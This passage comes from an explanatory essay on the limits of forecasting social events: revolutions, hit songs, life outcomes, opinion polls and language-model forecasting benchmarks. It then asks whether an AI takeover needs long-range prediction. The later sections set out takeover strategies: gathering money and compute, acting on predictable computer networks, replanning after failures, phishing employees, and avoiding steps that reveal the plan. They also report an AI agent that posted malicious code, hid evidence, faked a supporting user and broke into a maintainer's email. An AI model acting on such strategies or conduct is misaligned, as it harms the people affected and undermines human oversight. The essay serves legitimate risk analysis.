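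People can also react to the same news in opposite ways. Shamaileh compared survey samples from Sudan taken around the time of the Tunisian and Egyptian revolutions, and found that criticism of the Sudanese government fell. His explanation is that revolt had come to seem more likely, and that people who remembered a long civil war feared the result. The Sudanese may instead have become more afraid to answer interviewers honestly. Either way, a forecaster who assumed that revolution always spreads would have been wrong about Sudan in 2011, though protesters there helped bring down the president eight years later.

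Kuran wrote in 1998 that if a popular movement toppled one Arab autocracy, hidden dissidents in other Arab states might rise up too. This conditional forecast correctly described how the uprisings would spread, but not where or when they would begin.

Reading private messages would reveal more about people's intentions, but not decisions they haven't made yet. The East German secret police, the Stasi, opened letters, tapped telephones and had well over 100,000 informants. On 31 August 1989 its chief, Erich Mielke, asked his regional commanders whether an uprising like that of 17 June 1953 was about to break out. One of them assured him that it was not, and that the Stasi was there to prevent it. The Stasi knew about the discontent, but many of the people who marched in October had probably not yet decided to do so in August. People who suspect surveillance also start to censor their letters.

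Search engines record questions that people might not ask aloud, but a search for news of a protest may come from a supporter, an opponent or someone worried about traffic. Public posts have helped forecast unrest a short time ahead. *'Beating the News' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan et al., 2014) describes a system that forecast unrest in ten Latin American countries using tweets, news and economic data. The system correctly forecast the rise and fall in the number of incidents during Brazil's protests of June 2013, when people were already organizing openly.

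The youth protests of 2025 left even more evidence of this kind. On 4 September, Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms while young people were sharing videos of politicians' children living in luxury. Protests began on 8 September. Police killed 19 people that day, and the prime minister resigned the next day. In Madagascar, protests over power and water cuts started on 25 September, and the president lost power within three weeks, after an army unit sided with the crowds. Moroccans organized large protests on the chat platform Discord that autumn, but their government survived.

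Anyone could have read the grievances and many of the plans in all three countries. Reading them would have given a few days' warning of the protests but much less of the outcome, which in Madagascar depended on soldiers. Kuran's model allows for differences in influence by giving a lieutenant in the capital more weight than a peasant in a remote region. Forecasting a revolution may require knowing the thresholds of a few hundred officers, who have the best reasons to hide them.

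Publishing the forecast could also change what happens, a problem much like the one posed by Scriven's defiant chooser. Kuran notes that if a trusted institute announced that a regime was close to collapse, the announcement might start the revolution or lead the government to prevent one.

### Knowing where and knowing when

Political scientists have had more success ranking countries by risk. The best-known system comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a group of researchers funded by the CIA. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010) describe it in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*. They collected cases from 1955 to 2003 in which a civil war or a collapse of democracy began, and compared each with countries that had stayed stable. Their model uses only a few facts about a country two years earlier: regime type, infant mortality, conflict in neighbouring states,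 and official discrimination against minorities. The model told the two groups apart with over 80% accuracy.

That accuracy is impressive for such a simple model, but the model would produce many false alarms. Suppose trouble starts in three of 150 countries, and the model is right about 80% of both the troubled and the stable ones. It will flag two or three of the troubled countries and about 29 of the stable ones, so only one warning in 13 will be followed by a crisis. The model is also little help in predicting timing, because infant mortality and regime type barely change from month to month. And the task force did not count moves from dictatorship to democracy as instability, so a correct forecast for East Germany in 1989 would have been "stable".

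Every month ViEWS, a project of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, forecasts political violence up to three years ahead, for whole countries and for squares of land about 55 kilometres across. In 2020 it held a contest for other researchers to forecast how the level of violence in Africa would change between October 2020 and March 2021, and fifteen teams entered. Vesco, Hegre and colleagues (2022) report in *United They Stand* that a simple combination of the entries did better than the average entry. The war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, broke out during those six months, but an average score across the continent reveals little about whether anyone foresaw it. In a second contest, launched in 2023, teams had to forecast a range of possible death tolls and were scored with CRPS, as in the measles tests.

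Most of the accuracy in conflict forecasting comes from wars that are already going on. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, ten are at war. Each war has a 5% chance of ending in a given month, and each peaceful country has a one in 500 chance of starting one. A forecaster who always predicts no change will be correct about 99.3% of the time but will never predict an outbreak. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2022) call predicting first outbreaks in peaceful countries the hard problem.

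Their earlier study, *Reading Between the Lines* (2018), shows that newspaper text can help predict when armed conflict will begin, including in countries that had been peaceful. They used a program to sort articles into topics, and based their predictions on how each country's mix of topics changed over time. The press may give less warning of protests than of wars. Armed groups usually have to recruit, buy weapons and make threats before they fight, whereas the East Germans who filled the streets in October 1989 had little to prepare.

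A forecaster can correctly estimate a country's risk of revolution and still fail to predict when one will happen. Suppose a brittle regime has a 2% chance of falling in any given month. It has about a 70% chance of falling within five years, but the best forecast for any single month, including the month it falls, is that it will survive. The forecaster's score for that month therefore can't show whether they understood the country.

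### Language models and events already under way

Language models have predicted sudden escalation poorly, as the GPT-4o test described earlier showed. Newer tests include FutureX, a live leaderboard from 2025 with new questions every day. *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of how a public controversy unfolds. It uses five real events: a harassment dispute at a university library in Wuhan, a conflict between the United States and Iran, the American law against TikTok, a crisis at the computer maker Super Micro, and Donald Trump's tariffs.

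For each event, the researchers combined news reports and social media posts into a timeline and cut it off at 25 different dates. A model read everything before the cutoff and answered questions about what came next. To stop models from answering from memory, the researchers replaced all the names and shifted all the dates by the same number of days, up to 180. Other language models tried to identify the disguised events, and the researchers removed clues until those models could no longer do so.

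The models received two scores out of 100. The first depends on the average gap between the probability a model gave and what happened, so answering 50% every time scores exactly 50. The second measures how closely a model dated events that occurred, and always guessing the middle of the possible period gives a score of about 50.

| Model | Probabilities | Dates | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3 | 74.6 | 75.0 |
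| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.9 | 67.3 | 70.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.5 | 70.0 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.5 | 64.9 | 63.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.3 | 63.6 | 63.4 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 64.3 | 62.6 | 63.4 |

The first score rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 60% chance, a forecast of 60% will be off by 0.48 on average, while a forecast of 100% will be off by only 0.40. Wang and colleagues rescored the answers with the Brier score and a logarithmic score, and the models' ranking stayed the same.

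The disguise is also hard to assess. Putting the real names and dates back raised the first score by only one point on average. This may mean that the models were not relying on memory, or that they recognized some of the stories even in disguise.

The models gave too much probability to a story in the headlines continuing over the next days or weeks. They were also better at rejecting events that didn't happen, averaging 76.1, than at expecting events that did, averaging 60.3. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, at 38 points. A forecaster that leans towards rejecting events would seem sensible in most weeks but would be slow to predict a revolution.

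Simulating the public didn't improve the score in a test by Wang and colleagues. They tested MiroFish, a program in which many copies of a language model play members of a society and react to one another. It scored 63.1, slightly below the 63.4 of the model it was built on. Simulated citizens probably can't reveal people's hidden thresholds for joining a protest if the underlying model has no information about them.

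None of the five events was a revolution, and all of them were already in the news at the first cutoff, so the test doesn't cover the start of unrest in a previously calm country. The library dispute was the closest to a spontaneous public outcry, and the models did worst on its dates. GPT-5.5 scored 55.6 there, compared with 84 or 85 on TikTok, Super Micro and the tariffs. This may be because courts, regulators and governments often set deadlines in advance in those three cases, while public outcries have no schedule, but with only five events it could also be a coincidence.

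## Hit songs, life outcomes and changing attitudes

People copy one another's tastes as well as their protests, and a hit song, like a riot, can grow from small early differences. But researchers can run a song's history more than once. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), using a website called Music Lab. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a site for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by bands they didn't know.

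The researchers assigned visitors at random to versions of the site. In one, visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. In eight others, they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same version had downloaded each song. All eight began with the same songs and no downloads, so they were in effect eight independent histories of one small music market.

To measure unpredictability, the researchers compared each song's share of downloads across pairs of versions. A song with 6% in one version and 2% in another would differ by four percentage points. On average, these differences were larger between versions that showed download counts than between groups of visitors who chose independently. Showing the counts also made success more unequal, with popular songs taking a larger share. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead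 of scattering them over the page.

Quality still mattered. The songs that did best without visible counts never did very badly with them, and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

### Why describing the song better doesn't help

A simple model shows how copying produces this uncertainty. Two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new visitor downloads one of them, with a probability equal to that song's current share of downloads. If the first visitor picks song A, the second will pick it with a probability of two thirds. A standard result in probability theory is that A's share eventually settles, but every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. So in half of all runs, one song gets more than three quarters of the downloads. If visitors chose by tossing a coin instead, each song would nearly always have between 47% and 53%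 of the downloads after 1,000 visitors.

A forecaster could know everything about these two songs, the kind of people who visited, and anything else that was identical across Music Lab's eight versions, and still have no idea which song would win. Salganik, Dodds and Watts conclude that learning more about the songs or the participants could not remove this uncertainty.

But a forecaster can learn a lot by watching the early downloads. In the model, if 70 of the first 100 downloads are for song A, its final share will be between about 61% and 78% in 95% of runs. A forecaster who somehow knew which visitor would arrive next, and what that visitor would do, could forecast more accurately. The uncertainty is irreducible only for someone who has to forecast before the first downloads.

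Within each version, the visitors seemed to agree about which songs were good, so the winners would have looked like obvious hits afterwards. A model trained on one such history could treat its winners as inevitable, as it might with revolutions.

Hit songs could be harder or easier to forecast in real markets than in Music Lab. The researchers expected social influence to be much stronger outside the laboratory, where critics and advertisers play a part. But a forecaster can also use a record company's advertising budget to help predict which songs will get an early lead.

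### Thousands of facts about each family

Individual lives are also hard to predict. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams took part in 2017. The organizers gave the teams 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

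The organizers scored the predictions with R², which compares a model's errors with those from predicting the average for everyone:

R² = 1 − (model's total squared error ÷ total squared error of the average)

On the R² scale, a perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average.

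The best entries were only somewhat better than a simple benchmark with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her education and her marital status when the child was born, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine. For events such as eviction, the errors were largest for the families that experienced them.

This was easier than real forecasting because the teams also had the age-15 outcomes for half of the families. If a recession had hurt all the families after the children turned nine, the teams could have seen its effects in those outcomes.

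The machine learning methods used in the Challenge are now old. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used better-prepared data on the same families and trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes. The median R² was 0.03. A model with one variable did nearly as well, with an R² lower by a median of 0.01.

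Some outcomes were much more predictable, such as a teenager's height, with an R² of 0.62, but the child's sex and height at nine were enough to match that score. Cantrell and colleagues used conventional methods and only about 2,100 families, so their results don't show what the newest models could do with more data.

*LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) takes a newer approach, training a language model on the lives of about 65,000 people from a long-running German survey, each written out as text. The model predicted the next event in a person's life, such as a marriage, a new job or an illness. It named the right type of event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for XGBoost, a conventional machine learning method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for XGBoost.

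So the language model mainly improved the timing. These percentages can't be compared with the R² scores from the Challenge, and some events follow a schedule. The start of military service, for example, is almost always followed by its end. The model did worse at longer range. When told which event was coming and asked when, it was off by 4.2 years on average.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the Challenge to argue that AI could not run a planned economy. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, he thinks AI fails at such predictions because nobody can collect enough data, though he accepts that it may still give accurate probability ranges. The Challenge's results fit this explanation, since all the teams tended to make large errors on the same families, whatever method they used, and their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth. The results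 suggest that the data lacked something important about those families, but they don't show whether anyone could have collected it when the children were nine. For example, a parent's layoff when the child was 15 may have depended on a decision that the employer had not yet made six years earlier.

### Forecasting a country's attitudes for a year

Accidents in individual lives partly cancel out in an average. Cantrell and colleagues found a small effect of this kind, with a median R² of 0.06 for measures that combined several answers and 0.02 for the rest. A national average might therefore be easier to forecast than a single life.

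The Forecasting Collaborative (2023) tested this in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*. It gave 86 teams of scientists monthly American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias. Each team chose which measures to forecast for the 12 months from May 2020. In a second round that November, 120 teams made forecasts with six more months of data.

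The organizers compared these forecasts with those from three simple methods. The first used the historical average, the second carried the latest value forward with random changes like those of the past, and the third extended a straight-line trend. In the first round, the scientists did significantly better than all three methods on only one of the 12 measures, people's stated bias about gender and careers. In the second round, they did so on five, but their forecasts of polarization were much worse than those from the straight-line method.

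Beating all three methods is a demanding test, because nobody knew in advance which would do best. When the organizers compared the scientists with the average of the three instead, the scientists were more accurate on three measures in the first round and seven in the second. But the difficulty of the test doesn't easily explain why the scientists were more accurate than 802 members of the public on only four of twelve measures.

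The first year of the pandemic was an unusual time to test forecasters, and the historical data went back only to 2017. Teams did better if they had studied the subject, combined several disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data. Expertise seems to help, though often not enough to beat a simple calculation.

### The slow rise in support for same-sex marriage

Most attitudes change little in a year, so a forecast that repeats the latest figure is hard to beat. Over decades, they can change a lot. In 1988 the General Social Survey, a regular survey of Americans, asked whether homosexual couples should have the right to marry, and just over a tenth agreed. The survey didn't repeat the question until 2004, so a forecaster in the early 1990s would have had only one figure and couldn't have extended a trend.

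The polling company Gallup found 27% support for same-sex marriage in 1996 and 40% in 2009, a rise of one percentage point a year. At that rate, a majority would have supported it from about 2019, but Gallup found its first majority in 2011. By 2015 support had reached 60%, up from 37% in 2005. At this faster rate, support would have reached 83% in 2025, but Gallup found 68%.

The direction was easier to foresee than the speed. Young adults were much more supportive than older ones, so support would probably have grown even if nobody had changed their mind. Suppose that each year 2% of adults die and are replaced by 18-year-olds whose support is 40 points higher. Support would then rise by 0.8 points a year, or about five points between 2009 and 2015. It rose by 20 points, so most of the rise must have come from people who changed their minds or became willing to say what they already thought.

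Forecasters could have used population tables to estimate the effect of generational replacement, but they had no similar data for persuasion. Even a perfect forecast of opinion would not have predicted the date of the legal change, which came in 2015, when the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide by five votes to four.

### How well do language models represent past change?

Language models tend to understate slow changes in attitudes, even changes that have already happened. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four recent models how people in 40 countries would answer questions about their values, then compared the replies with surveys from 1999 to 2023. When the prompt named no year, the models placed most countries close to their positions in the latest survey. But the survey that best matched a model's answer was, on average,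 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one.

Ten countries had moved in a clear direction. When the researchers told the models the year of each survey, the models typically reproduced between 45% and 68% of this movement. Six other countries had reversed course, and the four models reproduced these reversals in 4 of 24 cases. To count, a model's output had to show a sharp turn and at least half the real movement.

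All these surveys predate the models' release, so this was a test of recall. Daryani and colleagues caution that a model may contain more information about the past than such a prompt brings out. Still, a model that understates past change could easily understate future change too.

*Beyond Static Snapshots* (Pi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to forecasting. It trained models on the earlier survey answers of Chinese and American social groups, supplied major news events, and had them predict the groups' answers for 2017 and 2018. This improved results by up to 34% over a basic version, but the models' original training data may have included text about those years. The models also predicted only each group's most common answer, which wouldn't change if support for something fell from 80% to 55%.

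### Simulated respondents and polls taken after training

A fairer test uses polls taken after the models were trained. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 250 questions from polls conducted between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and asked 16 language models to estimate the percentage of respondents choosing each answer. The models couldn't search the web.

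The researchers expressed accuracy as a number of people. A model is worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a poll of r people chosen at random:

r = V ÷ G

G is the model's average squared error, and V is the average squared error of a poll of one person. On the new polls, the models were as accurate as random polls of 7 to 49 people. For a question that splits people 60 to 40, a random poll of 49 people is typically off by seven percentage points.

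These scores mostly measure how well a model has learned existing public opinion, because opinion on many questions had probably changed little since its training. The best evidence about change comes from 44 questions that one pollster asked again within five weeks, typically 12 days later. A forecaster could use the earlier result as the prediction.

| Basis for predicting the later poll | Worth in respondents | Typical error on a 60–40 question |
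|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 18 to 86 | 12 to 5 points |
| Earlier poll alone | 286 | 2.9 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2, shown the earlier poll | 390 | 2.5 points |

Without seeing the earlier poll, none of the models came close to matching its accuracy. When shown the poll, Claude Fable 5.2 improved on it, while the other models' gains were small enough to be luck. Claude Fable 5.2 may have reduced random errors in the earlier poll by moving odd results towards more plausible ones, rather than foreseen any change in attitudes. On average, it changed the poll's figures by less than one percentage point.

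New polls matter because a model may have memorized the results of older ones. Claude Fable 5.2's predictions were as informative as answers from 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, but no more informative than answers from 79 respondents on any of the six other survey programmes. Bang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized some of the General Social Survey results, which researchers cite widely.

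Missing news doesn't seem to be the main reason for the models' errors on new polls. Giving Claude Fable 5.2 recent results from other pollsters raised the value of its predictions only from the equivalent of 30 respondents to 31, while giving it results from other questions in the same survey raised it to 54. The same-survey results contain more information about how the pollster words its questions, whom it reaches, and what respondents think on closely related issues.

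Combining models didn't help much either. On the new polls, all 16 together were as accurate as a sample of 50 respondents, and the best model alone was as accurate as a sample of 49. On the older surveys, when the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. Agreement between forecasters was poor evidence that they were right, as it was for the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge.

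Some researchers instead have a model play many individual people and interview each of them. This can produce apparent changes of opinion that never happened. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared simulated people with real people who had answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. About 8% of the real answers switched sides. With one language model, standard simulation methods switched 15–18% of answers, although nothing had happened between the interviews. A new method reduced this to 7%, but with another model it produced almost no switching.

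Simulated individuals are also poor predictors of real people's answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) found that none of four language models predicted a person's answers better than the strongest conventional method, and that using a larger model didn't solve the problem.

The models do better at predicting how people will react to a particular message. According to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), earlier simulations predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. In these experiments, researchers choose the message and measure the response soon afterwards. A forecaster predicting how opinion will change over ten years would also have to know which messages people will hear and how much people will persuade one another.

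### How accurate could a forecaster become?

If people and machines both do little better than simple methods, they may be close to the limit of what anyone can predict. A 2010 study of American football games and cinema ticket sales provides some evidence for this. Prediction markets had errors only 3% smaller than those of simple statistical models for football, and 6% smaller for films. The football model used only home advantage and each team's win-loss record, while the film model used the number of screens showing a film and the number of Google searches for it.

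Daniel Reeves, who worked on that study, thinks that forecasters may have little room left to improve. Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) that he is about 70% confident that AI systems will far surpass the best human forecasters. One of his reasons is that sports leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep teams evenly matched, because few people would watch a game if they already knew the result.

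The researchers in the 2010 study had anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between winning and losing teams, where markets still had only a small advantage over the simple model. Alexander finds this unconvincing because geopolitical forecasters have already done much better than the football results would suggest. The football markets' Brier score was 0.04 better than the score from answering 50% to every question, while the professionals on Metaculus beat that baseline by 0.13.

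A forecaster could get part of that difference with little skill. Two thirds of the questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament resolved to no, so answering 33% every time would have gained nearly 0.03. But the comparison shows that a limit measured on football doesn't apply to politics. Some political questions, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, are much easier to predict than almost any football game.

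Alexander then estimates how well the best possible AI might forecast. He uses a scale on which professional forecasters score 35 and a perfect forecaster scores 100, and makes three assumptions about how far an AI could surpass the best people. To show what the scores would mean, he estimates the average probability the AI would have given to hypothetical events that a prediction market put at 50% and that then happened.

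| Assumed lead of the AI over the best people | Score | Probability given to events that happen | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As large as the markets' lead over simple models in 2010 | 56 | 54% | 0.23 |
| As large as the lead of Samotsvety, an exceptional forecasting team, over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% | 0.22 |
| Comparable to the lead of chess programs over the best human players | 85 | 62% | 0.19 |

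The last column follows from his percentages. If half of the events happen and the AI is well calibrated, its average Brier score is (1 − a) ÷ 2, where a is the average probability it gives to the events that happen. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. On questions where the market is undecided, the AI's score would still be about three quarters of that, even under the most generous assumption.

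These estimates are very rough, as Alexander acknowledges. He guessed some of the scores with back-of-the-envelope calculations, increasingly with the help of AI. The scale is logarithmic, so equal gaps in score don't represent equal amounts of progress. His figure for Samotsvety comes from the team's own page about its record, and he describes that page as something of an advertisement. The chess estimate converts an advantage measured in pawns into forecasting points, but politics may not leave people as much room to improve as chess does.

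None of his three methods measures irreducible uncertainty. Music Lab's researchers could observe some of it because they had eight histories to compare, but nobody can rerun a year of world politics. How much can be predicted also depends on the question and how far ahead the forecast is. Alexander suggests that a sufficiently brilliant forecaster could know almost everything there is to know about whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, but that seems doubtful because the answer depends partly on what voters and governments decide to allow, and they will be influenced by one another's choices over more than twenty years.

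## Whether taking control requires long-range prediction

Limits on long-range forecasting would protect people from an AI takeover only if an AI needed long-range forecasts to take control. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that it would. The two computer scientists expect AI to surpass people in many technical fields, including hacking, but they doubt that it would gain a similar advantage in strategy. Their reasoning has four steps:

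1. To take control of the world, an AI would have to plan over long periods and across large numbers of people who react to one another.
2. Beyond some horizon, society is so unpredictable that even a very intelligent forecaster does no better than someone using rules of thumb.
3. People can build powerful AI tools that have only short-term goals, such as writing a program or designing a bridge.
4. An AI with long-term goals would therefore face people equipped with such tools, and its extra intelligence would give it little strategic advantage over them.

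Barak and Edelman illustrate the last step with two competing companies. A human chief executive runs one, with AI engineers and advisers, and an AI runs the other. The AI might choose a strategy too complicated for anyone to check, as when a chess program sacrifices its queen for reasons that become clear only many moves later. Barak and Edelman think such strategies work much less well in business than in chess, because chance events keep disrupting them.

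Some of their evidence comes from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, but chief executives of large companies scored only 0.85 and members of parliament 0.7. The chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors, so companies could presumably have hired more intelligent ones if that had helped. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) offers another explanation, that companies may accept slightly less intelligence in exchange for other qualities, such as charisma. The scores are also weak evidence about an AI whose abilities lie far outside the human range.

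The third step depends on how developers train AI. Barak and Edelman pointed out that GPT-3, which learned to predict one token at a time, did not give up accuracy on one word to make later words easier to predict. It could have done so by writing "blah" over and over, since the next "blah" is easy to predict after about ten repetitions. They also expected long plans to be hard to learn by trial and error. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a learner will get through 100 actions 37% of the time but 1,000 actions only 0.004% of the time, so on the longer plan it will almost never receive a reward to learn from.

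When they wrote this, training by reward had had little success outside games. Developers now rely on it heavily, and models can complete many software tasks that take a person hours. Those tasks are still far shorter than a plan lasting years, but short-term tools have become harder to separate from long-term planners.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) supports the second step with chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially until they make the forecast useless. Weather simulations, for example, become less accurate than historical averages after about ten days.

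A companion piece by AI Impacts works through the example of a pinball bouncing between three round disks. If the ball arrives slightly to one side of where the player expected, it meets the curved surface at a slightly different angle. The reflection doubles that difference, and the error widens as the ball travels to the next disk. At each bounce, the uncertainty in the ball's position grows by a factor of at least about

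2 × distance between disks ÷ radius of a disk

For disks with a radius of 2 cm that stand 5 cm apart, each bounce multiplies the uncertainty in the ball's position by 5. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the middle of one could miss it. Quantum physics prevents anyone from fixing the ball's starting position much more precisely than the width of an atom without making its speed less certain, so no intelligence could predict many more bounces.

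Even before that limit, extra precision extends prediction only a little. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, and a machine a million times more precise can predict only about nine more.

Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behavior unpredictable too, which would make it harder for an AI to control a person precisely for long. AI Impacts applies this to a story sometimes told about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In the story, the AI says something that slightly changes its operator's tone of voice in the next conversation. This starts a chain of events that no human could follow, ending in the construction of machines that kill everyone. AI Impacts calls the idea ridiculous because the AI would have to predict something unpredictable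 somewhere along the chain.

The argument works well against that plan, but other plans don't need such detail. Nobody has shown that society as a whole is chaotic in the technical sense, and averages can be predictable even when individual events are not. Suppose that an AI sends a fraudulent email to 1,000 employees, each of whom has a 0.5% chance of falling for it. The AI can't know who will, but there is a 99% chance that somebody does. (The same arithmetic can work against the AI. If each employee also has a 0.5% chance of reporting the email, somebody almost certainly will.)

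AI Impacts itself doubts Barak and Edelman's conclusion. It accepts that chaos makes a superintelligence's advantage smaller than one might expect, but sees no reason to think it is close to zero, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

### Are people already near the ceiling?

A 2025 prediction by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tests part of this argument. They wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans worked in teams with simple software, because people are already close to the irreducible error. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that this limit can move, since better polls allow better forecasts. But they think a trained team with simple tools can extract almost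 everything useful from whatever data there is. They don't believe a machine can win at forecasting by calculating faster, as it can in chess.

The contests of 2026 have not refuted the prediction, because the best bots matched teams of professionals but did not clearly beat them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical essay, claimed that the prediction was already failing, although AI still trailed superforecasters by about 20% at the time. It cited a projection that AI would catch up by mid-2027. AI caught up about a year sooner, which should make us less confident that people will keep pace for long.

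If people really are near the limit, the bots' scores should level off around the professionals' scores rather than keep improving and pull ahead. Two matches with a gap close to zero can't distinguish these possibilities, though another year of matches might. Even a clear win for the bots would be on questions about the next few months, while Barak and Edelman's argument is about years.

In some fields, machines have gone from below human level to above it very quickly. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, note that within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. But Go involves no chance or hidden information, so no irreducible error stops a program from improving. Predicting protein shapes may be a better comparison. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports that human efforts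 had levelled off at about 40% accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. A forecaster at that point might have wrongly concluded that the problem itself ruled out further progress, when only the existing methods had reached their limit.

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, first written in 2016, argues that it would be a coincidence if the limit on prediction lay near the human level. The width of the birth canal and the brain's energy needs have limited human intelligence, and neither has anything to do with how predictable politics is. The paper also cites a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away. In that range, greater skill tripled the forecasting horizon. We don't know whether it could also extend a horizon from three years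 to nine.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability depends more on tools than on biology, and that the tools include AI, so people will improve along with the machines. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this makes their claim true by definition, since any improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in people. It points to chess, where teams of people and programs were stronger than programs alone until around 2013, when the human contribution became useless. If the same happens in strategy, Barak and Edelman's human chief executive will eventually do best by never overruling the AI advisers.

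### Planning and replanning

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, and fails if any step fails. The chance that all 20 succeed is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the planner can retry each failed step once at the same odds, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the whole plan succeeds about 82% of the time. To do as well without retries, the planner would have to cut the failure rate of every step from 10% to 1%. In an unpredictable world, the planner may be able to retry failed steps even if it may not be able to make each step that reliable on the first attempt.

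*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* accepts that no AI could make a single "superplan" covering every possibility, but argues that this wouldn't stop one from taking control. An expert at a board game can't work out a winning strategy from the first move either, but wins by responding better than the opponent as the game develops. AI Impacts makes a similar point about the weather. People can influence it to some extent by seeding clouds if they adjust what they do each day as new measurements come in, but not with one intervention planned months ahead.

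An AI agent has already improvised in this way. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute gave a task to an agent based on Anthropic's Claude, and the agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete it. A maintainer of the code was an obstacle. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that the agent hid evidence of what it had done, invented a second user to vouch for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. The agent could respond to this obstacle whether or not it had foreseen it.

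A planner can also choose to act where outcomes are easier to predict. Expert pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. This keeps the ball away from the chaotic part of the board, so they don't need to predict a long series of bounces. An AI might similarly choose to act on a computer network, which behaves much more predictably than a parliament.

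Some resources, such as money and computing power, are useful whatever happens next, so collecting them requires less foresight than a plan in which every step must work. A small advantage is enough if the AI can use it many times. Someone with a 52% chance of winning each of 1,000 independent even-money bets of equal size will finish ahead about 89% of the time.

Finally, an AI could make its opponents do more of the predicting, because it would know about its own inventions while people would have to anticipate them or react after seeing them. Before August 1945, American but not Japanese commanders could make plans that relied on the atomic bomb. But an inventor still has to guess how others will respond. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, although American intelligence had considered 1953 the most likely date.

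### When there is no second chance

The 82% figure is based on the assumptions that nothing is lost when a step fails and that the next attempt is as likely to work as the first. The following table shows the effect of changing these assumptions one at a time.

| After a failed step | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| The planner can't try again | 12% |
| One retry, with a 90% chance of success | 82% |
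| One retry, with a 50% chance because the same mistake may recur | 36% |
| One retry with a 90% chance, but 30% of failures end the plan first | 47% |
| One retry with a 90% chance for 15 steps, and none for the other five | 51% |

A retry helps less when both attempts depend on the same belief. If an AI has misjudged how soldiers will respond to an order, sending the order again will probably fail too. The AI could learn from the first failure, but only if it can tell what went wrong.

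A failed attempt can also reveal the plan. A thief who finds one door locked can try the next, unless the first attempt set off an alarm. People who discover that an AI is trying to take control may disconnect it or cut off its access to money and computers. They may also warn others, which would make every later step harder.

Some opportunities come only once. Barak and Edelman point out that nobody in the real world can go back to an earlier position and try another move, as a chess program can. An AI can practise in simulations, but they would help more with steps that depend on software or physics than with steps that depend on people, whom language models still simulate rather poorly.

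The argument from unpredictability is strongest when a plan requires several steps that are uncertain, visible and irreversible. An AI needs much less foresight if it can avoid such steps or delay them until it has a large advantage.

### When people respond to the model

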